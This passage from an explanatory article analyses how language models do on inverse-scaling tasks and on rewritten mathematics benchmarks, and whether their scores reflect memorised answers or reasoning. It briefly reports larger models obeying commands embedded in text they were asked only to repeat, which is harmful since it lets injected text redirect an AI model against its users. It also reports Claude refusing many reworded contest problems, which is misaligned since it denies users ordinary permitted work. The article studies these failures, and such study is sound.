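| | 540B | 40.2 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Redefine | 8B | 64.7 | 65.2 | 62.5 |
| | 540B | 44.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 |

For the largest model, the example alone accounted for most of the gain on Memo Trap (26 of 42 points) and on Redefine (21 of 27). An example of a famous quote with a strange ending adds no knowledge and only shows that the strange ending is the intended answer. So the model could already do much of what the task required, but didn't do it when the question came without an example.

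The near-perfect scores on Modus Tollens need more caution because the models could have copied the example's answer, which was presumably "Yes", like every answer in the set. But the 8-billion-parameter model saw the same example without the reasoning and still scored 0%. A prompt with no example gives clearer evidence that reasoning helped. When Wei and colleagues added only "Let's think step by step", the largest model's score rose from 76.0% to 95.4%.

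With that instruction, the largest model's accuracy fell to 17.0% on Redefine and 0.3% on Memo Trap, the other two tasks. The models had to write out their answers, and only an exact match counted, so they could no longer expect about 50% from guessing. Wei and colleagues often found that the models wrote no reasoning on tasks where accuracy dropped, so these figures don't reliably show how reasoning would have affected accuracy.

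### Scores that fell during training

Comparing models of different sizes does not show whether the extra parameters or the extra training text strengthened memorisation. Michaelov and Bergen separated the two using Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Each model's parameter count stays fixed, so any decline in its performance from one copy to a later one must come from further training.

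Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in the first version of *Emergent inabilities?*, tested seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on the four tasks that had won in the first round. The larger models' performance fell on two of them, an early form of Redefine that used only mathematics and one in which models had to repeat a famous quotation with its last word changed. On the quotations, the three largest models held steady until about 32 billion training tokens and then declined sharply, while smaller models held steady or improved.

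The published version of *Emergent Inabilities?* (2023) added a 12-billion-parameter model and used ten of the prize tasks, along with two forms of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its results differed from those of the earlier, smaller study. The 12-billion-parameter model got worse on eight of the twelve tests as training went on, but the evidence is clear for only five. Those five do not include the final version of Redefine or the broader task that replaced the quotations, on which only the largest model declined. Modus Tollens showed no clear pattern.

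Memo Trap is one of the five. Its scores fell with more parameters and with more training tokens, and fell faster during training in the larger models. This is good evidence for the memory explanation, since a larger model trained on more text should have memorised famous phrases best. According to the same study, the prize organisers' four causes don't cleanly separate the tasks that declined from those that didn't.

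### How newer models do

By 2025, most of the failures had disappeared. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran nine of the prize tasks on three reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. All three stayed above 98% on Modus Tollens, however long they reasoned. On Redefine, longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 and made little difference to the other two. The exception was Memo Trap, where longer reasoning raised the scores of o3 and o4-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off.

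These results come with two reservations. The organisers had released the questions publicly, so later models may have trained on them. The answer to every Modus Tollens question was also still "Yes", so a score of 98% is weak evidence of logical skill.

Syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, provide better evidence because researchers can change their content while keeping the logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. In one, the premises are that all things with an engine need oil and that cars need oil, and the conclusion is that cars have engines. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Half of the syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", so a model can't rely on knowledge of the world.

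| Model | Logic and plausibility agree (%) | Logic and plausibility conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 |

The best models hardly depend on familiar content, so their scores are hard to explain by recall of particular arguments. Syllogism forms are few enough to memorise, but learning them and applying them to any words would still be a useful kind of generalisation. Size is also a poor guide to performance here. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, scores far higher than Llama 3.3 70B, although it has less than a third of the parameters.

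The low scores may partly reflect a tendency to answer "incorrect" rather than a bias towards plausible conclusions. Poddar and colleagues count conclusions in invented words as implausible, so they class a valid argument about "blargs" as a conflict between logic and plausibility. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 items where the two agree are invalid arguments, compared with only 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that rejected every argument would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, not far from the smallest Llama's 82.0% and 35.2%.

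Plausibility does still interfere with logic in many models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews studies that found the effect in syllogisms, in propositional logic and in a card puzzle about conditional rules. The problem was live enough in 2026 for SemEval, a yearly set of competitions in language processing, to devote a task to it. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), one of the entries, the organisers scored systems by

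score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

where CE, the content effect, measures how much plausibility sways the answers. A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy, and one with a content effect of 1 loses 41% of it.

Open models from 2024 still showed the pattern that Redefine had found. *Code over Words* (2026) tested whether Llama 3 models would accept counterintuitive changes to the rules of a game. When the rules were in plain English, the 70-billion-parameter model kept to the usual meanings more than the 8-billion-parameter one did. When the rules were written as variable assignments in code, the larger model no longer did this and outperformed the smaller one. Code removes most of the associations that the English words carry, so the second version is an easier test. But the reversal suggests that the larger model could reason with the new rules, and that its memory of ordinary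 usage interfered when they were in English.

### Longer reasoning can bring the problem back

A reasoning model can also scale by writing more before it answers. Gema and colleagues built tasks on which this lowers accuracy. In one, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was almost perfect with little or no reasoning but fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five such distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

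The R1 figures come from sampling five answers to each question and ranking them by length. This controls for the difficulty of the question, but it can't show that length caused the errors, because a model may also write more after it has made a mistake. The Claude result is stronger evidence, since it also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy fell with length when models determined how long to reason, but under set budgets the trends were mixed and several models improved.

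Another of the new tasks, which presents trivial questions in the form of famous paradoxes, resembles Memo Trap more closely. In one question, the model is told the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and has to work out how many rooms there are. The models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it, though the answer is one. Adding irrelevant material tended to raise accuracy, most clearly in o3, apparently because it made the paradox harder to recognise. Here the models had memorised a method rather than a sentence, and longer reasoning gave them more opportunity to apply it.

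The training method affects whether longer reasoning hurts performance. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model's performance fell sharply with longer reasoning when it had no reasoning training, and that longer reasoning brought no clear benefit after ordinary reinforcement learning. When training rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, longer reasoning helped, up to a point. The best score, 77.1%, came with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

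### Waiting for a larger model

The weakness on Modus Tollens disappeared within months, although extending the contest's curves in 2022 would have predicted that it would last. Waiting for newer models did not dependably fix such weaknesses, however. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but failed Memo Trap, and McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody knew how to predict the scale at which a given task would recover. Ameya Prabhu, one of the organisers, told Communications of the ACM that only some tasks had shown a U-shape.

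In Prompt Injection, another winning task, the model must repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any commands they contain. Models improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute and then got worse, as they became capable enough to carry out the commands they were supposed to ignore.

Where scores recovered, size was seldom the only change. GPT-4 and the reasoning models of 2025 differ from their predecessors in data and training as well as size, and their developers don't publish enough to separate the effects. PaLM allows a cleaner comparison, because Google trained its three larger versions on the same number of tokens. On Memo Trap, going from 62 to 540 billion parameters raised accuracy by 9 points, while showing the 62-billion-parameter model a single solved example raised it by 39.

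## Mathematics problems rewritten to expose memorised answers

Unlike in Memo Trap and Redefine, a model that remembers an answer in an ordinary mathematics exam gets the same mark as one that works it out. To tell the two apart, researchers rewrite the problems. They try to keep the difficulty the same, change whatever a memorising model would rely on, and measure how far the score drops.

Most of this work starts from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Its 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95%, but the problems had been public for three years and could easily have entered the models' training data.

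### One problem altered three ways

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which, leaving out the last clause, a boy called Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The table shows how three shortcuts would perform on altered versions of the problem. The changed number and changed condition are invented for illustration, while the irrelevant clause comes from the study.

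| Version | Correct answer | Model recalls the answer | Model recalls the steps | Model turns every number into an operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| He picks 40 on Friday | 178 | 190 | 178 | 178 |
| Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 | 190 | 190 | 185 |
| On Sunday he picks as many as he already has | 204 | 190 | 190 | 190 or 204 |

Changing a number exposes only a model that recalls the answer. Adding the irrelevant fact exposes a model that has learned to use every number in the text, but not one that recalls the answer, because the answer stays the same. Changing the condition exposes recalled steps as well as recalled answers, because doubling Friday's count is no longer correct.

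Rewording a problem can also help show whether a model relies on memory. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that such a model should tend to repeat its old answer after a small edit that changes the problem's meaning, and may lose the right answer after a rewording that keeps the meaning the same.

### New problems in the same style

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, so he must sell them at $44 each. The team kept the set private, so the models they tested could not have trained on it.

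Most of the effort went into matching the difficulty of GSM8K. Writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote another with the same number. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. It also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

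The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all. But even the models with large drops solved many problems that they can't have seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved over half of GSM1k, about the same share as Llama2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Recalled answers may explain a few points of Phi-2's score, but not most of it.

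Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral removed test questions from the training data of its largest model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the answers.

This is plausible, and it changes what a small drop means. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the original test and can solve a share g of fresh problems. If the memorised problems are of average difficulty, then

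original score = c + (1 − c)g

new score = g

drop = c(1 − g)

For Phi-2, g is about 0.5 and the drop is 0.06, so c is about 12%. A model that had memorised just as much but could solve 95% of fresh problems would drop by only 0.6 points, which is less than the comparison's standard error of about 0.9 points at that level. So the absence of a drop in strong models shows that they could solve nearly all the problems without memorised answers, but not that they had memorised less.

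Zhang and colleagues looked for memorised text more directly by measuring the probability each model assigned to the wording of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but there were clear exceptions. The Llemma models assigned the wording a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet their scores barely dropped. The score of Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL dropped a lot, although it assigned the wording a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward for correct reasoning steps, which may have passed on solutions to GSM8K problems without the problems themselves. Developers can also fit a test indirectly, by collecting similar training problems or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

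### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 problems and tested 25 models. Each prompt contained eight solved examples with written reasoning. They also made GSM-NoOp, a version with an added irrelevant sentence. The table gives scores in per cent for models of several sizes.

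| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Change in points | Irrelevant sentence added | Share of the score in column 3 that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 46.0 | 40.1 | −5.9 | 15.7 | 39% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | −7.9 | 22.3 | 28% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | −3.7 | 30.0 | 34% |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | −4.3 | 18.0 | 22% |
| Phi-3 small | 89.0 | 83.7 | −5.3 | 24.5 | 29% |
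| Phi-3 medium | 89.0 | 82.5 | −6.5 | 29.4 | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | −3.3 | 54.1 | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | −0.1 | 63.1 | 66% |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | +1.5 | 66.0 | 70% |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | −3.3 | 77.4 | 83% |

Most models did worse with new names and numbers, but the drop varied inconsistently with model size. It grew with size in Phi-3, rose and then fell in Gemma 2, and shrank almost to nothing from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o. Changing only the names had much less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models match a question to similar ones in their training data and imitate the steps. They also name contamination as one possible reason for the drop.

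The drops are uncertain because each model answered only 100 original problems. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* re-analysed the results and found that the variation between sets of problems was no larger than chance would produce. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula makes error bars too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

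How much chance matters here depends on whether a model is consistent. Let p₁ to p₁₀₀ be its probabilities of solving a random version of each template. If the original problem is just one more version, the number of originals it solves has variance

p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p₁₀₀(1 − p₁₀₀)

A model that solves each of the 100 templates 80% of the time would average 80%, but its score on the original problems would typically be off by 4 points. A model that always solves 80 templates and never solves the other 20 would score exactly 80% every time. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a model with real understanding should behave like the second one. They compared scores on the 50 sets of new problems with the original score, which they treated as exact, and found significant drops in most models. They concede that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their data on Gemma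 2 9B match neither of the two hypothetical models.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 of the open models and fitted a formula that gives each template its own difficulty. Only eight models performed significantly differently on the rewritten problems than on the originals. All eight have nine billion parameters or fewer, but so do nearly all the models tested, so this is no evidence that size helps. Because each template has only one original problem, the test could also miss a real drop of a few points.

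Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems contain larger numbers. Their measure of a problem's digit load is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in its text:

γ = log₁₀ n₁ + log₁₀ n₂ + …

A problem with the numbers 10 and 100 has γ = 1 + 2 = 3. After allowing for this load, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the change was also no longer significant under any of four new prompt formats, in which the team reworded the solved examples or asked for a short program. The new formats used the same altered problems, so a model that relied on memorised answers should still have struggled.

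One template is based on a problem about 62 toys, including 31 building blocks, but it draws the total from between 100 and 500. A post in ICLR Blogposts measured how often two small models make addition errors and estimated how much the larger numbers alone would lower their accuracy on this problem. The estimate was about 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini, close to its overall drop of 5.9, but only 0.8 points for Llama 3 8B. Because this is one template out of 100, the estimates show only that arithmetic errors could explain some of the drops.

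Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions and found that 98.9% of equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. If a solution has three equations and any error makes it wrong, the chance of getting all three right falls from 96.7% to 95.0%. That accounts for less than 2 of the 7.9 points the model lost, so arithmetic errors leave much of the drop unexplained.

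People also forget to carry a digit or copy a number wrongly, and nobody concludes from this that they memorised the exercise. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that people with pen and paper rarely make such mistakes on sums this simple, but they cite no measurements. Timing people on both sets of problems, as Zhang and colleagues did, would help settle this.

### An irrelevant sentence

Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered scores far more. In the problem with the smaller kiwis, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185. In another problem, o1-preview cut today's prices by 10% because the text mentioned that prices were lower last year.

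Gemma 2's score fell by more points at 27 billion parameters than at 2 billion, because the smaller model's score was low to begin with. The share of the original score that a model kept is a better measure. This share rose with size in Phi-3 and from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, but did not rise steadily in Gemma 2. o1-preview had the best result, but it is a reasoning model, so size alone may not explain its lead.

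These errors may not be failures to reason, since a reader could assume that a teacher would mention the small kiwis only if they mattered. In one printed example, the question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left out the donated items. The answer key counts this as a mistake, although the question's wording partly suggests it.

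*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, tested this explanation. Apple had not released its irrelevant-sentence problems, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to add distracting statements to GSM-Symbolic problems. GPT-5.5 classified the added statements as truly irrelevant in only 117 of the 945 usable problems. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the Apple study. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points on the 117 problems, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero.

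The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because the version tested was the one available when the Apple study came out, so newer training can't explain why a loss of about 32 points nearly disappeared. The difference must come from the problems. Ambiguity is the most likely cause, but a language model did the filtering, and it may have removed the sentences that confuse language models. The two models that judged the sentences also agreed poorly, with one keeping 12% and the other 36%, although the drops were negligible under both. Human judges would make the result more convincing.

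### A change that defeats the old method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models have memorised the steps of a solution rather than the answer. Doctoral students made two separate edits, one simple and one hard, to each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection based on American high-school competitions. Both edits change the answer and make equally small changes to the text, but the original method still works only after the simple edit.

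In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The problem asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three and ten of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit directly between the first and the third. There are 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten people can be in the middle, with the two neighbours in either order, so 20 choices qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed half of its 20 attempts. In 30% of the failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

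The table gives scores in per cent for nine of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Share of original score kept after hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 60% |
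| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9 | 41.9 | 26.5 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.6 | 27.6 | 11.8 | 43% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 27% |

Stronger models kept more of their score after the hard edit, but even the reasoning models lost 14 to 16 points, which is too much to be chance. The drop does not measure memorisation, because the hard versions are also harder to solve. Some, for example, have polynomials of higher degree or numbers too large for trial and error. A model with no memory of the originals would still score lower on the hard versions than on the originals.

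To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on problems whose easier versions the model could solve. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. Those percentages represent only eight and five answers, so the true shares could easily be half or one and a half times as large. If 40% is right, memorised methods account for about 8 points of o1-mini's drop, roughly half the total. Its other errors were ordinary mistakes. Stronger models make fewer of these, so memorised methods account for a larger share of their remaining errors.

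The team found only one case of word-for-word copying, in which a model repeated its answer to the original problem. More often, a model ignored the changed condition or used a familiar technique without checking that it applied. When the prompt included the original problem and its solution, models solved some hard versions they had missed before but failed others they had solved, so most gained less than 5 points overall.

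The simple edits give cleaner evidence about recalled answers. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. Recall should matter more for the training problems. The table gives the number of problems solved before and after the simple edit, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Training problems, original | Training problems, edited | Test problems, original | Test problems, edited |
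|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 53 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 58 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 113 | 100 | 74 | 73 |
| o1-mini | 154 | 153 | 109 | 112 |

MetaMath-13B is the clearest case of memorisation in these studies. After edits that left the solution method unchanged, it lost more than three quarters of its correct answers on the training problems, but its accuracy on the test problems did not fall.

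The losses shrink as the models get stronger, but the formula for the drop again suggests caution. Rearranged, it gives

c = (original score − new score) / (1 − new score)

This figure is 27% (41/152) for MetaMath, 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 20% for GPT-4o and 9% for o1-mini. GPT-4o lost fewer answers than Llama but may have memorised just as many, since it could solve more of the memorised problems without having memorised them. The o1-mini figure is based on a single problem, so it means very little.

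### Later tests on contest problems

By 2026, GSM8K and MATH were too easy to separate the leading models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) takes problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder American contest, and applies 13 automatic changes to the text that preserve its meaning and difficulty. The three closed models mostly kept their accuracy, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. All five open models lost accuracy, and those with 120 billion parameters were no more robust than those with 7 billion.

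This counts against the idea that size alone makes a model robust, at least among open models. It is weaker evidence of memorisation, because some of the failures came from how the altered text splits into tokens, and others from models losing track of their own long reasoning. A model could fail for either reason on a problem it had never seen.

Larger models do seem better at noticing mistakes. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested 13 models by inserting errors into their chain of thought. When the error was a wrong calculation, models with 3 billion parameters lost 50–60% of their accuracy, while models with over 100 billion lost only 5–10%. The test left the problems unchanged, so it can't detect recalled answers, but it suggests that larger models are less likely to follow a wrong step just because it appears in their chain of thought.

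### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, left the questions alone and asked which training documents had shaped the answers. The exact way to find out would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the results. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so they used an estimate known as an influence function:

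influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of its answer, and L is its loss on the document. The last term gives the direction in which slightly more weight on the document would push the parameters. H, a matrix of second derivatives, converts that push into an estimated change in the trained model, and the first term converts that change into a rise or fall in the answer's probability. To check the method, the team removed the most influential documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

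They applied the method to two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to 5 million documents from both models' training data. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. Each mathematical question involved doing two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line, or solving a linear equation.

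The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions it almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. Each document also tended to have less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one.

The influential documents for mathematics often showed a procedure, such as a formula or computer code for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that had different numbers, whereas the models mostly drew on different documents for different factual questions. This is consistent with the models having learned a method from many examples, and hard to explain if they look up stored answers.

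The evidence on the effect of model size is weak. The larger model's lower figure might mean that it depends less on documents that state the answer, but only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, and even the larger model is small by current standards.

The method also makes strong simplifications, ignoring many of the model's parameters and treating its layers as independent. The 5 million documents are only a sample of the training data, so an important one could be missing. The calculation leaves out the influence of the later training that taught the models to follow instructions, and exam problems can enter the training data at that stage too. Ruis and colleagues also chose kinds of problems that the models could already solve at least 80% of the time, and recall may matter more on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

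Learning a procedure from documents is a form of generalisation, but the model may still not know when the procedure applies. A model could learn from many documents how to count groups of neighbours around a table, get the right answer for 12 people instead of ten, and still wrongly answer 1/12 when the order of the presenters matters.

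## What raised mathematics scores from 2024 to 2026

A model that uses a familiar method without checking whether it fits will do badly on unfamiliar problems. FrontierMath, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of unfamiliar problems that mathematicians wrote for it, most of them still unpublished. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. When the test first appeared, Epoch AI reported that models solved less than 2% of the problems.

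In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5%. By May 2026 the best score was 48%. In September the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Two of the 43 are public and normally don't count, so the score fits 40 correct answers out of 41.

Part of the last jump comes from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI repaired 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If no model could get credit for any of those 19, a perfect model would have scored about 62% on the old set, and a score of 48% would have meant solving 77% of the sound problems. That is the extreme case, because some of the faults probably didn't stop models from getting credit. The rise from 5% to 48% came before the corrections, so they can't explain it.

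Leaked solutions are another possible explanation. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 scored problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI didn't have. Leakage would produce the opposite pattern. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI had solutions and 42% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant. OpenAI also has access to part of the corrected set, but if GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem out of 41, it missed at most one that OpenAI had never seen.

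In 2021, the Gopher team doubted that scale alone would bring breakthroughs on tasks such as mathematics. The new scores don't show whether the team was right, because developers changed much besides scale.

### Four methods and what each one scales

The simplest method is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its steps and uses the earlier ones to predict the next. A longer answer also gives the model more computation. Predicting one token takes a model with N parameters about 2N operations, by the count behind the 6ND rule, so writing T tokens takes about 2NT. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations on a one-letter answer and 2 × 10¹⁶ on a solution of 100,000 tokens. FrontierMath allows a model up to a million tokens per problem, including those it reads, and lets it run Python code.

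Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model to write better chains. The training program takes a problem with a known answer, has the model write several solutions, and checks each final answer automatically. It then adjusts the parameters so that the successful solutions become more probable. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024, solution i receives the weight

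Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight solutions are correct, those two get a weight of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, reports that this kind of training raised a base model's average score on the 2024 AIME contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. A base model is one trained only to predict text. The model had 671 billion parameters before and after, so added size does not explain the gain. This is what we would expect if the weak-training-signal explanation is right, although the training problems may have resembled the contest.

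More computation per answer also helps. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the score rose again, to 86.7%, without further training. A model can also use the extra computation on one long attempt. Researchers on OpenAI's 2025 Mathematical Olympiad model told Scientific American that they had moved from problems that take a person minutes to ones that take hours, and that extra thinking time brought surprising gains. According to a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, thinking time was seconds for o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, and hours for the Olympiad model.

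In search with a proof checker, the model writes its proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a step fails, Lean returns an error, and the model can repair the step or try another approach. Because Lean checks the argument itself, this works even when nobody knows the answer. The same check can supply the reward during training.

| Method | What increases | Scaling in the sense used so far? |
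|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Tokens written per answer | No, the trained model stays the same |
| Reinforcement learning | Training compute | Yes, in compute, with parameters unchanged |
| Longer or repeated attempts | Operations per answer | No |
| Search with a proof checker | Operations per answer, plus checks | No, unless developers also train on the results |

### What more parameters contributed

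OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its lead comes from its parameter count. Prices are a poor guide to size because they also reflect hardware and profit margins. Open models offer some evidence, though they are less capable. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the same 800,000 or so examples, most of them worked solutions. Four were built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and their AIME scores rose with size.

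| Parameters | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 |
| 32 billion | 72.6 |

The contest has 30 problems, so the first step up in size adds eight correct answers and the last adds less than one. The two smaller models also started from versions of Qwen with extra mathematics training, which may have narrowed their gap with the larger models. Size clearly mattered among the smaller models, but the 32-billion-parameter model nearly matched DeepSeek's much larger one after reinforcement learning, so parameter count alone explains little of what changed between 2024 and 2025.

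### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing, so reinforcement learning seems able to strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. For a problem that a model solves with probability p per attempt, the chance of success within k attempts is

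pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A hypothetical test with two problems shows why k matters. Suppose the base model solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 50% |

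Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made existing ability more reliable but narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Models that learned from a stronger model's solutions, however, could solve problems beyond their base model's range.

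*Spurious Rewards*, by Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues, supports this view. In 2025 they trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on 500 MATH problems rose by 21 points, compared with 29 with correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model already had. They largely failed to improve models from other families.

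Some of what the training brought out may have been memorised. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH problem, and it completed more than half of them word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only training with correct rewards steadily improved performance. This kind of contamination could also inflate a base model's score over many attempts, which complicates Yue and colleagues' comparison on tests that were already public.

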